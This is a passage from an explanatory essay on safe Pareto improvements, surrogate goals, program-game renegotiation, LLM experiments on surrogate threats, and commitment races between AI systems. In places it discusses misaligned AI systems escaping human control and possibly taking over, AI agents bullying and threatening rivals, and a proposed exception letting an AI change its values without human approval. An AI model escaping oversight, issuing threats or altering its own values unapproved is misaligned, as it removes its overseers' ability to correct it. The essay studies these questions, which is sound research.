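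The general definition concerns the programs that the parties use to bargain, where a program is any rule that determines a party's conduct given the conduct or programs of others. Let p be the list of programs that the parties would otherwise use, and let f be a transformation that turns it into a new list, f(p). Write uᵢ for party i's payoff. The transformation is an SPI on a set P of possible lists if

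uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p in P,

and if the inequality is strict for at least one party and at least one p. The word "safe" refers to "every p in P". An ordinary compromise improves on the outcome the parties expect, and they may expect different things. In Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves. An SPI avoids that disagreement because it is at least as good for both drivers whichever of them is right.

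### A worked example

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which player 2 has an extra option, Concede. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

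Player 2 would never choose Concede, because Swerve gives them a higher payoff whether player 1 dares (1 against 0) or swerves (3 against 0). Swerve therefore strictly dominates Concede, and game theorists drop strictly dominated options when predicting play. Without Concede, the game is ordinary Chicken, where the players' combined payoff is at most 6. If player 2 conceded, the combined payoff would be 8. The SPI lets the players use this larger total without changing the contest over who gets the better deal.

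They do this with a token game, a device from an earlier paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. Each player privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same moment. The words have no effect of their own. But the players have already bound themselves to act in the real game according to what the papers say:

| What the papers say | Binding action in the real game | Payment | Payoffs | Payoffs without the agreement |
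|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | Both dare (5 chances in 12) or both swerve (7 in 12) | None | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |
| 1 "dare", 2 "swerve" | 1 dares, 2 concedes | 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| 1 "swerve", 2 "dare" | 1 dares, 2 concedes | 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 1 dares, 2 concedes | 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

Every original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so −9 turns into −2, 1 into 3, and 3 into 4, while 5 stays the same. Nobody does worse in any row, and in each row at least one player does better.

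This guarantee assumes that the players write down what they would otherwise have done. In the real game, a player whose opponent dares gains 10 by swerving (1 instead of −9), and a player whose opponent swerves gains 2 by daring (5 instead of 3). In the token game, these gains are 5 and 1. Their ratio is the same, so in either game a player should dare if the chance that the opponent dares is below one in six.

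It also explains why the agreement still includes a real chance of a crash. Mutual daring has to stay as unattractive, relative to the other outcomes, as it was in the original game. If the result were comfortable when both players wrote "dare", they would write it more often, and the comparison with the original game would no longer hold.

Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by relabelling the options and rescaling each player's payoffs with a positive multiplier and a constant. The theory assumes that players ignore strictly dominated options and play isomorphic games the same way. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) defend this approach by comparing it with the alternative of predicting which equilibrium the players will reach, a problem they regard as unsolved and probably unsolvable. Judging that two games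 with the same structure will have the same outcome is easier than predicting that outcome. The assumption is still a claim about how people or machines behave, and it could fail for a negotiator who responds to the word "war" as well as to the payoffs.

### When an improvement exists

Chicken with Concede is a convenient example because the players have an unused option that would be good for them jointly. The 2026 paper works out how much the players need, depending on what they can commit to.

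If the players can pay each other, an SPI exists whenever no outcome that survives the removal of dominated options has the highest combined payoff in the full game. Chicken with Concede meets this condition because its surviving outcomes total at most 6, while the highest total in the full game is 8. If some surviving outcomes do have the highest total, an SPI exists only when some player gets the same payoff in all of those highest-total outcomes, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest among all surviving outcomes, and the player gets a different payoff in at least one other surviving outcome.

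Without the Concede option, the two players' payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except the crash, and each player can get 5, 3 or 1 in those outcomes. The players then have no SPI, even with payments. If player 1's reward for daring alone rises from 5 to 6, that outcome becomes the only one with the highest total, and 6 is player 1's best payoff. An SPI now exists, and it changes each of player 1's payoffs v to 0.8v + 1.2. Player 1 then loses only 6 in a crash, while player 2 still loses 9 and gains nothing from the arrangement in any outcome.

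Players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which this is essential. To improve one of player 1's bad outcomes, the players have to choose an action that also benefits player 2. That benefit would upset the balance of player 2's incentives, so player 2 must commit to destroying it. In two-player games, such commitments help only in a narrow set of cases. When a token game alone can't produce an SPI, adding them sometimes makes one possible, but it benefits only one player.

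The most powerful method brings in an outside bettor. In ordinary Chicken, the players agree that they will always swerve in the real game, whatever they write in the token game. They also create a security that pays its holder 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. If both write "dare", the players swerve for 3 each and pay the holder 12 each, which leaves them with −9 each, the same as after a crash. For the other results, they pay each other whatever reproduces the original payoffs. The players gain by selling the security to the bettor and sharing the price. If each player writes "dare" with probability one in six, the security is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 on average. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected combined payoff from 5⅓ to 6, the highest possible in the game.

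This works in almost every game if some bettor thinks a wasteful outcome is possible. It fails only when all the surviving outcomes have the same combined payoff and no discarded outcome has a higher one. But the bettor must be unable to influence play, since the holder of such a security profits from conflict. The players must also keep the sale price hidden until they have finished, because a high price would reveal that somebody expects conflict. The results with payments or bettors also assume that parties can transfer value without loss or limit, which is a reasonable approximation for two wealthy firms but a poor one for states that may lose territory or lives.

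Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often SPIs exist in random games. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 options, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. The second row of the table shows the method from the desert example, in which principals change what their delegates try to achieve.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games with an SPI that benefits both players |
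|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Changing the delegates' goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Changing the delegates' goals, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Most of the 46.3 per cent comes from games in which token games with payments can help only one player, as in the lopsided version of Chicken above. These make up 33 per cent of all games. If both players must gain, the figure drops to 13.3 per cent, only slightly above the 12.1 per cent for changed goals with payments. A player who gains nothing has no reason to object to an SPI, but little reason to help set one up. Random payoffs are also a crude model of real disputes, which often arise because both sides want the same thing. These figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating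 how often AI systems could use one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding an SPI by changing delegates' goals is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. For token games, with or without burning and payments, standard linear programming efficiently finds the best SPI, or gets arbitrarily close to the best when no SPI is optimal.

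### Programs that renegotiate

An SPI can also take the form of a fallback. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider parties who each submit a computer program to act for them. The programs can read one another's code before they act. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the party would have submitted anyway, and it works in steps:

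1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both defaults ran against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it compares the improvement it is willing to accept with the one the other program is willing to accept.
4. If they match, it carries out its part of the improvement. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

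The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two AI systems negotiating over the values of a powerful successor. By default, System A demands that half of the successor's values be its own. System B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so the device goes off.

With renegotiation programs, A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80, but each program adds a clause that applies only if the other has it too. Under this clause, if the demands conflict, both sides try to take over by force without using doomsday devices. One of them will probably lose everything, but both prefer this to certain destruction. They never have to agree on what a fair share is. They could also choose a gentler fallback, such as simulating the war and abiding by the result. As a historical precedent, the Center mentions single combat, in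 which two champions fought in place of their armies.

A self-interested party has a simple reason to add such a clause. Suppose A adds one. If B's program doesn't renegotiate, or specifies a different fallback, A's program does what it would have done anyway. If the fallbacks match, A gets something better than the conflict. A therefore never loses by adding the clause, provided that B's program doesn't treat A worse for having it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if parties are certain renegotiation won't be punished in this way, each always has a renegotiation program that it considers at least as good as any program without renegotiation.

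### Why a party might still refuse

That proof depends heavily on the no-punishment assumption. An SPI makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it and keeps their original demands, but a party deciding whether to join has to consider how the others will respond.

An SPI may lead the parties to raise their demands, because it makes refusal less dangerous. Suppose B would ask for only 50 per cent if A's refusal meant doomsday. If refusal means only a contest, B might ask for 80 per cent, and A would have to fight for the half it could have had peacefully without the agreement. To reassure A, B needs to show participation independence, meaning it demands the same whether or not A joins the SPI. If A can verify this, joining cannot weaken its position, because staying out would not get it a better offer.

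Participation independence may not be enough. Suppose that B expects A to join the SPI and demands 60 per cent, and would still demand 60 if A stayed out. This satisfies participation independence, but B would have demanded only 50 if it had known from the beginning that A would stay out. Expecting an SPI has led B to demand more, so if A does stay out, conflict is more likely than if nobody had thought of SPIs. The stronger condition, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls foreknowledge independence, is that a party's demands must be what they would have been had it known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. The Center hasn't settled whether parties need this condition before they will agree to an SPI.

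Both conditions concern what a party would have done in other circumstances, which a counterpart can't observe directly. In the model, the counterpart can work this out by reading the other party's code. Outside the model, a government or company would have to show how its AI system would have bargained if history had gone differently, and a promise would not be very convincing.

Another problem is that a counterpart that stays out of the SPI altogether may take A's willingness to use fallbacks as a sign that A fears conflict, and push harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that A doesn't expect this. The argument for this assumption is that A can restrict its fallback to counterparts who haven't raised their demands in response to it, so that pushing harder would forfeit the benefit. But some parties may refuse to examine A's commitments that closely, because they worry that doing so would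 let A exploit them. They might base their demands only on whether A uses SPIs at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk also reports a flaw in one of the published algorithms, which offers its fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart risks little by bargaining harder. The fix looks easy, but the Center had not yet confirmed it formally.

Parties willing to use an SPI may still disagree about which one. In Chicken with Concede, the players could replace 0.5v + 2.5 with v + 1, which adds 1 to every payoff. A player who expects to dare while the other swerves would prefer the new agreement, which gives them 6 instead of 5, but a player who expects both to dare would prefer the original, which gives them −2 instead of −8. The players could also give the whole surplus to player 1, who would gain 2 in every outcome while player 2 gained nothing. All three agreements are SPIs, so the players have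 something new to bargain over.

The method affects how serious this problem is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that when the players changed their delegates' goals without payments, their favourite SPIs nearly always coincided, and only 0.2 per cent of random games led to a real dispute. In token games with payments, 8.4 per cent did. Payments create more ways to improve on conflict, but they also let the players argue about how to divide the improvement. Such disputes should matter less in the doomsday example, where almost any fallback is much better for both sides than the device.

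DiGiovanni and colleagues demonstrate a partial solution with two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

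Each program announces a set of acceptable fallbacks, because if each named only one, they might name different ones and fail to agree again. Each set can depend on the other program's set, and a rule fixed in advance selects an outcome that appears in both. A party can include modest improvements in its set without giving up its favourite. To avoid rewarding stubbornness, it needs only to leave out any fallback that would give a stubborn counterpart more than the counterpart would have got by conceding completely.

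Under assumptions similar to the earlier one about punishment, both parties have reason to make their sets at least this generous. Each is then guaranteed at least the worst payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 each, the value of the unpopular slot 3. In a dispute over a fixed prize, it may be no better than surrendering the whole prize peacefully. This guarantee is low, but a war can leave both sides far worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be raised in general, because parties with sufficiently optimistic beliefs may still fail to agree on anything better.

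### Oesterheld's gap

Oesterheld himself points out a weakness in the case for SPIs in his essay *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. As the Center on Long-Term Risk restates the problem, the definition compares each way of bargaining, p, only with its own transformed version, f(p). It shows that f(p) is at least as good as p, but not that f(p) is at least as good as some other way of bargaining, q.

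For example, in Chicken with Concede, if both players would otherwise swerve, the token game gives player 1 a payoff of 4 instead of the 3 they would get in the real game. But player 1 would get 5 in the real game by daring while player 2 swerves. If player 1 could bring this about by publicly committing to dare, they may ask why leaving the matter to a delegate should be the baseline, even though the token game improves on it. The original theory assumes that baseline.

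Renegotiation programs narrow the gap because any program can serve as the default, including one that always dares. Player 1 can keep this aggressive commitment and add a fallback in case player 2 has made the same one. The comparison then covers every strategy player 1 might have preferred, but it still relies on the assumptions that the players can read each other's code and that renegotiation goes unpunished.

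Oesterheld also discusses another response, splitting the decision into stages. An agent first decides whether to adopt a surrogate goal, holding its other plans fixed, and only then considers tougher policies, such as refusing all threats. The order matters because an agent that already cares about platinum spheres has something to lose if a threatener makes one, so it has reason to set its demands as carefully as it would have under the original threat. An agent that sets its demands first can be reckless, because it knows it will later adopt a surrogate goal and that threats will then target that goal instead of what it cares about now.

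## Is there reason to develop surrogate goals apart from preventing extreme suffering?

The value of surrogate goals and other SPIs depends on how often bargaining will fail, how much harm the failures will do, and whether AI systems would avoid that harm without extra research. Someone without suffering-focused views could agree with a suffering-focused researcher on every probability and still think there is much less harm to prevent.

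### Surrogate goals in language models

There is little near-term reason to develop surrogate goals unless they work in the kind of AI systems that companies use. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe are the first experiments on this. Their surrogate goal is to prevent a threatener from burning its own money. Suppose someone threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves a market. The business's AI agent should be exactly as likely to give in if the threat is to burn the $100 instead.

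The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the money that spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, and the agent should ignore that threat.

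They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the matching ordinary ones.
- A three-step method uses separate conversations. In the first, the model decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second conversation rewrites the threat as the ordinary one, and a third responds to the rewritten version.
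- A variant of the three-step method uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step method uses separate conversations because a model that knows it faces a surrogate threat may notice that burning money doesn't harm its user, and refuse more often. Threateners would then go back to ordinary threats. The model that makes the decision never sees the surrogate threat, so if the detection and rewriting are perfect, it must respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

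For each scenario, Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was slightly worse, and the simple prompt was much worse. This ranking was the same across the models they tested. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method detectably changed how models responded to ordinary threats.

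A surrogate goal can also affect behaviour when nobody is making threats. An agent that hates burning money might, for example, campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers wrote 1,216 situations in which an agent could prevent money from burning and measured how much each method changed the probability that it would do so.

| Method | Approximate change in probability |
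|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | Over 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt considerably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method is best overall.

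The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the weak results for simple prompting may not hold for newer ones. The researchers also had to shape the behaviour they wanted to preserve. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The final prompts therefore included detailed advice on when to give in.

No threatener took part in the experiment, which is a larger limitation. The experiment shows that a target can treat two threats alike, but a surrogate goal works only if the threatener also switches to the harmless threat. Both threats cost the threatener the same, so even a threatener convinced that the target treats them alike would have no reason to prefer the harmless one. The agents were also limited to giving in or refusing, whereas a real business might answer negative advertisements with its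 own campaign. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Are commercial threats costly enough?

How much a surrogate goal reduces a target's expected loss depends on how often the target refuses. In Clifton's threat game, a target that gives in with probability p expects to lose 5p + 10(1 − p), and the surrogate goal removes only the second term. For a target that gives in half the time, this reduces the expected loss of 7.5 by 5. For the company in the platinum sphere example, it reduces the expected loss of 5.5 by only 1. But if a target gives in less than two times in seven, the threatener expects to lose by making the threat, so there is no threat for the surrogate goal to deflect. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful to targets that refuse often, but not often enough to deter threats.

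Nobody knows how many businesses are in that position. The experiment's scenarios are invented, so they are not evidence of how common such threats are. Many commercial warnings are also not threats in the relevant sense. A competitor who warns that it will open a shop nearby and undercut your prices may expect to profit from doing so, in which case it has no reason to burn money instead.

Ransom for stolen data seems more promising, since this crime already happens and victims sometimes refuse to pay. But publishing the data costs a thief almost nothing, so a surrogate threat that costs the same to carry out would be to burn a few pennies. A company that feared this as much as a data leak would attract demands from people who had stolen nothing. It would have to respond only to people who could prove they held its data, and those people would have to trust what the company told them about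 its AI system's goals.

SPIs could also apply to ordinary disputes between firms, but an arrangement that benefits both firms may hurt their customers. Vojta Kovarik, a researcher who has examined objections to SPIs, points out that markets often depend on conflict between companies. If two firms agreed to avoid a price war, they would both gain at their customers' expense, and in most countries they would be breaking competition law. This harm counts against the research on near-term grounds.

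### Replacing a war that would kill everyone

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's doomsday example, two AI systems with conflicting demands fight for control without using their worst weapons. If the alternative is human extinction, preventing extinction is a clear reason to prefer this outcome, but its appeal also depends on which systems are fighting.

The case for surrogate goals is strongest when each AI system serves a human government. If surrogate goals make a conflict milder, people survive whichever side wins, and some of them remain in charge. But governments already have strong reasons to avoid a war that would kill their own citizens. Ord's estimates for nuclear war also suggest that most terrible wars would leave survivors even without surrogate goals, so most of the benefit of making them milder would be near-term.

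The case for surrogate goals is weaker in a war between humanity and a misaligned AI system. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) describes a period in which misaligned systems have escaped human control and could plausibly take over, but humanity could still defeat them. Both sides might then prefer a settlement to war. Suppose that war would kill everyone, and that in a milder contest humanity would win half the time. Losing control permanently is as bad as extinction on these grounds, so the milder contest prevents only half the loss. If the prospect of a milder contest made bargaining fail more than twice as often, humanity would be worse off. The requirement that neither side raise its demands is supposed to rule this out, but compliance is hard to verify.

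If both sides are misaligned AI systems, people may not benefit from an SPI, because it guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the parties that use it. Two such systems might agree to spare each other's data centres and still fight in a way that makes the planet uninhabitable.

The formal results also assume conditions that wartime enemies rarely meet. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* assumes simultaneous commitments, common knowledge that every commitment is credible, and knowledge of one another's payoffs and possible strategies. The Center believes the result is straightforward to extend to parties with private information. But states would probably have to reveal military secrets to simulate a war accurately enough to accept the simulated outcome.

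### Saving resources for a good future

Upside-focused people have a further reason to care about milder conflicts, because wars can destroy resources that a surviving civilisation could have used well. Forethought observes that difficulties with cooperation have caused much lost value and unnecessary risk, and lists surrogate goals among its recommended projects. It suggests experiments with current language models, such as testing whether they would keep a surrogate goal when modifying themselves or designing their successors. Neither these reasons nor the experiments require giving suffering special priority.

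How much loss an SPI would prevent depends on its form. A simulated war could preserve nearly everything that a real one would destroy. A surrogate goal spares the target the harm of an executed threat, but the threatener must still use almost as many resources to carry out the harmless threat as the real one. A surrogate goal would therefore prevent little of the loss in a war of attrition, where most of the waste comes from the resources each side uses to fight.

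A surrogate goal also wouldn't help an upside-focused person if the most ruthless party extorted half the galaxy without carrying out any threats. A suffering-focused person would mind this outcome less, provided the extortionist didn't use what it gained to cause suffering.

### The worst available threat

The case for surrogate goals also depends on the worst thing a threatener can do. The following example uses invented numbers. The best feasible future is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth 0. The expected future is worth 10, as in MacAskill's example, so painless extinction would lose 10. A threatener controls 1 per cent of all resources and uses them to carry out its worst threat.

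| Worst threat | Value lost | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the resources | 0.1 | One hundredth |
| Create suffering, weighted the same as happiness | 1.1 | About one ninth |
| Create suffering, weighted ten times as heavily | 10.1 | About the same |

The resources would have contributed 0.1 to the future. If the threatener uses them to create suffering equal to the happiness the resources could have produced, that subtracts another 1 at equal weight or another 10 at the heavier weight.

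Preventing this one threat is worth as much as preventing extinction to someone who gives suffering the heavier weight, but a hundredth as much to someone who sees an empty universe as the worst possibility. For the second person, surrogate goals would have to be far more tractable than extinction work to compete with it. Anyone who gives suffering ordinary weight falls between the two.

The argument breaks down in several ways. For example, a threatener with a doomsday device may be able to destroy everything with a tiny share of resources, and the loss is then at least 10 on any of these views. Such a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would also kill the threatener, but an AI system might survive a catastrophe that killed every human.

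The gap also narrows if the future is likely to go well. If the expected future is worth 90 instead of 10, destroying 1 per cent of resources loses 0.9, and using them to create suffering loses 1.9 if suffering is given ordinary weight, only about twice as much. But the gap widens if extreme suffering takes fewer resources to create than comparable happiness does.

Finally, targets may give in more often when a threat is worse. If a target gives in to threats of destruction 90 per cent of the time and to threats of suffering 99 per cent of the time, the expected loss from threats being carried out, at ordinary weight, is about 0.01 for both. Most of the damage from the worse threat comes from what the target gives up, which a surrogate goal can't reduce.

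### Would advanced AIs use SPIs anyway?

An SPI leaves every party that uses it better off, so highly capable AI systems might adopt one without human help. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that they probably will, but it argues for working on SPIs now because AI systems, or the people directing them, might mistakenly rule SPIs out before anyone has thought carefully about them.

One of its examples is a developer that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval, a seemingly sensible protection against misalignment. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the surviving system could not use one to deflect later threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, and thinks this would add very little misalignment risk.

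This example gives an extinction-focused reader no reason to develop surrogate goals, because humanity is already dead when the exception applies. An upside-focused reader has a reason only if the surviving system would build a valuable future. A suffering-focused reader has a reason either way.

SPIs could also become unavailable while people are still alive. A surrogate goal may work only if it is adopted before other bargaining commitments are made, so a government that let its AI system commit to tough positions first could lose the option without realising it. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that AI systems might adopt SPIs too late, after a conflict has begun. Both possibilities matter on all three grounds.

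Oesterheld has some sympathy for another objection, that people should work on the foundations of decision theory and game theory instead. On this view, AI systems that get the foundations right will discover SPIs or something better, and adding SPIs by hand won't help systems that get the foundations wrong. He still thinks SPI research is worthwhile, because using SPIs effectively may depend on subtle features of an AI system's design that developers would otherwise overlook.

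There is little evidence so far about how likely such mistakes are. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether they misunderstand SPIs even after reading about them. It expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports some initial work on these tests, but adds that very limited staff capacity is holding the agenda back.

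If AI systems would use SPIs nine times out of ten anyway, even completely successful research could help only in the remaining tenth of cases. Low-effort precautions still make sense, such as putting good explanations of SPIs in training data. More ambitious measures could backfire, for example by making AI systems so slow to commit that they also delay the commitments an SPI needs.

### Do SPIs add anything to ordinary contracts?

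Kovarik's main objection is that people will bargain differently once they know SPIs exist. For example, a merchant's caravans regularly meet robbers. Against armed robbers, a caravan gets a payoff of 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting, so it gives in. The robbers then agree to come unarmed if the caravans treat them as armed. Against unarmed robbers, giving in is worth 4 and resisting is worth 9. Once more than half the robbers come unarmed, the merchant does better by telling the caravans always to resist, so robbers who foresee this will keep their weapons.

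The agreement can fail without anyone breaking it on purpose. If merchants choose their guards somewhat at random, those with more aggressive guards will make more money and gradually displace the others. Companies could toughen their AI negotiators in the same way, by keeping the ones that get the best results.

One reply is that the caravan should make a stronger commitment, to work out how it would respond if all robbers were armed and respond that way to unarmed ones too. Robbers should disarm only for caravans that make this commitment. Kovarik agrees that this would work, but doesn't see how a merchant could make such a commitment, since a world in which nobody had thought of unarmed robbery might have developed quite differently. It seems more realistic to Kovarik for a very powerful AI system than for human institutions.

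Oesterheld accepts that the problem is serious when people make many decisions over years knowing that a surrogate goal will protect them later, but he thinks it is manageable in an isolated dispute. Two parties could each hire a lawyer and agree by contract to pay the lawyers as if harmless outcomes were harmful. The lawyers would know that their clients don't mind those outcomes, but would still have a financial reason to avoid them. A client could undermine this by hiring a more aggressive lawyer, though Oesterheld doubts that lawyers' aggressiveness is easy to judge in practice.

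Kovarik also gives a 75 per cent probability, labelled a wild guess, that SPIs mostly achieve what contracts and moderate openness already can. People have had both for a long time, yet they rarely seem to use SPIs explicitly. They may use something similar without noticing, as when two people have a shouting match but don't hit each other.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that binding contracts can in principle secure almost any outcome that is better for everyone than fighting. Choosing one is difficult, and parties have reason to misstate what they expect to happen without a contract. In Chicken, for example, a driver who privately expects to swerve might insist that the other driver will have to. An SPI is also a kind of contract, but parties can accept its terms without agreeing on what would happen otherwise.

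Some versions resemble familiar treaties. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises whose violation the other side can observe, including promises to give up certain actions, as in disarmament. These promises don't require anyone to read an AI system's code. They also make Kovarik's suspicion more plausible, since states already sign arms treaties without this theory.

Kovarik still considers the research useful, partly because AI systems may be better than people at making credible commitments and being transparent to each other. The objection is therefore strongest against near-term uses, where people choose and replace their AI negotiators and can make them tougher at any time.

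### A verdict on each ground

Near-term concerns are reason enough to run inexpensive experiments on surrogate goals, but not to make this work a priority. The most useful next test would include a threatener that can choose its threat and must decide whether to believe the target. A larger programme would be hard to justify without data on how much harm commercial threats do when they are carried out.

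Preventing extinction is a reason to work on SPIs for rival governments whose AI systems remain under human control, especially agreements to replace the most destructive forms of war. It is a much weaker reason to develop surrogate goals for misaligned systems or for AI systems that outlive humanity. Someone who only wants to prevent extinction would probably do better to fund alignment or direct efforts to prevent such wars, unless SPIs turn out to be unusually easy to put into practice.

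The upside-focused case is the strongest of the three because it treats wasted resources as a loss and still gives suffering its ordinary weight. It justifies keeping SPIs available and investigating how AI developers might accidentally rule them out. It may also justify making SPIs a leading priority, depending on how likely AI systems are to overlook them without help and how much of the future's value extortion would transfer rather than destroy.

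## What reasons remain for preventing races to make binding commitments?

SPIs make a clash between incompatible commitments less destructive. Keeping AI systems from making such commitments would also help, even where the parties can't agree on a milder way to fight. The argument that AI systems might race to bind themselves before their rivals do comes mainly from Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He described his claims as weakly held and wasn't certain the problem was big, but by September 2020 he thought it was among the most important things to think about.

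### Why it pays to commit first

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual. They choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore history, including whether somebody created their present options by bullying them. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless a reputation for weakness would do them more harm later.

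When two such AIs meet, each will adapt to any commitment it learns about, so each has an incentive to make the other adapt. The outcome depends on the order in which they learn things. An AI loses the race if it works out what its rival will commit to before settling its own commitment, even if the rival hasn't acted yet.

This gives both a reason to stop thinking early. Thinking longer would help an agent choose a better commitment, but it might also reveal the rival's commitment, and a consequentialist would then give in. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take a growing pot of money. Together they do best by letting it grow, but each wants to take it just before the other does.

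In his example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

These two standards of fairness can easily lead to different divisions. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of computing power and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has bound itself to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to about 117. Both are trying to be fair, but each sees the other as making an unfair demand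 that it must punish.

Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI might not foresee this, because the pressure to commit early pushes it to act before it is as wise as it will later become. He adds that even AGIs wiser than people could make mistakes nobody has anticipated.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. People can seldom bind themselves for life at will, but an AGI might do so by altering its code, and others could more easily believe the commitment. Some AGIs would be hard to retaliate against. Reputation might restrain them less, since a single threat could be devastating and they might not expect to meet many other powerful agents. People also do threaten and fight each other, particularly where no authority stands above them. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, told her parents she would hold her breath until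 they gave her candy, which was harmless only because she couldn't bind herself to do it.

Finally, an AGI that accepts the argument for committing before everyone else might fall for so many similar arguments that it would be too inept to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

Kokotajlo's argument works for agents that fit his definition, so its relevance to real AI systems depends largely on whether they will fit it too. In later discussions, he agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations gracefully. He worried that developers might build narrow consequentialists on purpose, because standard theories of rational choice describe such agents, or that a system early in its development might reason this way before it had learned anything better.

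### A race over 100 units

Two AIs must share 100 units. Each can either wait or commit to demanding 60, and neither sees the other's choice in time to respond with its own commitment.

| | AI 2 commits | AI 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 commits | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| AI 1 waits | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

In two equilibria, one AI commits, the other waits, and they waste nothing. But two similar AIs may have no way to settle which of them should yield. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with the same probability, q. Committing pays 60 if the other waits and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 60(1 − q). Waiting is worth 40q + 50(1 − q), which equals 50 − 10q. An AI is willing to choose at random only if the two are worth the same:

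60 − 60q = 50 − 10q, so q = 0.2.

Both AIs commit 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. Each gets 48 units on average, so the pair loses 4 of the 100.

Now suppose that a war also destroys things the AIs already had, so that each ends up with −100. Committing is then worth 60(1 − q) − 100q, or 60 − 160q, and setting this equal to 50 − 10q gives q = 1/15. Each AI commits about 6.7 per cent of the time, and war breaks out about 0.4 per cent of the time. A war now leaves the pair 300 units worse off than peace, up from 100, but their average loss falls from 4 units to about 1.3.

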